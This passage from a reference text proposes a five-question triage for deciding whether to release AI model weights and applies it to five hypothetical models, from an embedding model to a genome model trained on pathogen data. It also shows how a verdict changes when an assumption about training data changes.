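### A five-question triage

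The following triage is this reference's own application of these ideas and not a published standard. A publisher would answer five questions:

1. What is the worst plausible harm?
2. What is the marginal risk, compared with the best models and other tools already available?
3. How much would it cost to adapt the model to cause that harm?
4. Which controls would remain after release?
5. What benefits would people lose if the publisher restricted the model?

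If the answer to either of the first two questions is "very little", the developer can normally publish. Otherwise, the developer can use the third and fourth questions to help decide how strict the restrictions should be, and the fifth to look for a way to publish the useful part of the model without the dangerous part.

The third question is about the first person to adapt the model, not the average user. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can do this once and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

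The table assumes the embedding model, the reranker and the transcriber are about as good as existing open ones. The voice cloner is clearly more convincing than any public model. A laboratory trained the genome model on its own new measurements of viruses that infect people, and nobody else has those measurements.

| | Embedding model | Reranker | Transcriber | Voice cloner | Genome model trained on pathogen data |
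|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | Someone finds or recovers private text | A harmful or false passage reaches the user | A wrong dose in a medical record; mass surveillance of calls | Large-scale fraud; a faked political message | An outbreak that kills many people |
| Marginal risk | Very small | Very small | Small | Substantial | Possibly large |
| Cost of adapting it | None | None | None | A few seconds of audio | High; needs a skilled team and a laboratory |
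| Controls after release | Access to documents and vectors | Filters on documents and results | Human review; laws that bind users | Family code words; better bank checks | Screening of DNA orders; laboratory barriers |
| Benefits lost by restriction | Private, low-cost search | More accurate search | Private transcription in more languages | Personal voices for people who have lost their speech | Faster vaccine and drug research |
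| Verdict | Publish, with a warning about inversion attacks | Publish, with a short model card | Publish, with error rates for silence and each language | Publish with preset voices; offer the encoder through managed access | No public weights; managed access for specific projects |

The genome model gets the strictest verdict even though it would be the hardest to misuse. The embedding model could be misused without any adaptation, but the harm is limited and criminals can already use a similar model. The difficulty of misusing a model is reassuring only if the harm from a single success would be tolerable.

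The voice cloner gets a mixed verdict because its hazardous part, the voice encoder, is easy to separate. The genome model has no such part, because the same knowledge that would help a vaccine developer could also help an attacker.

### When a changed assumption changes the verdict

The verdict on the genome model depends heavily on its training data. If the laboratory had used only public viral sequences instead of its own measurements, a capable team could fine-tune an existing open model on the same sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning of this kind, Evo 2 became better at predicting which coronavirus variants would escape immunity.

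The laboratory could compare its model with a fine-tuned older one on a harmless task that needs similar skills. If the two performed about equally, the answer to the second question would change from "possibly large" to "small", and withholding the weights would keep little from the people most able to misuse them. The verdict would then change to offering a gated download to researchers with a confirmed affiliation.

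An unrestricted download would still be hard to justify. A finished model saves its users the work of fine-tuning, and the harmless task might not reveal an important difference. Confirming an affiliation takes a genuine researcher a few minutes, which is little to ask when the worst outcome is an outbreak. If the new model did clearly better than the old one, the laboratory should keep to managed access, even though all the model's training data was public.
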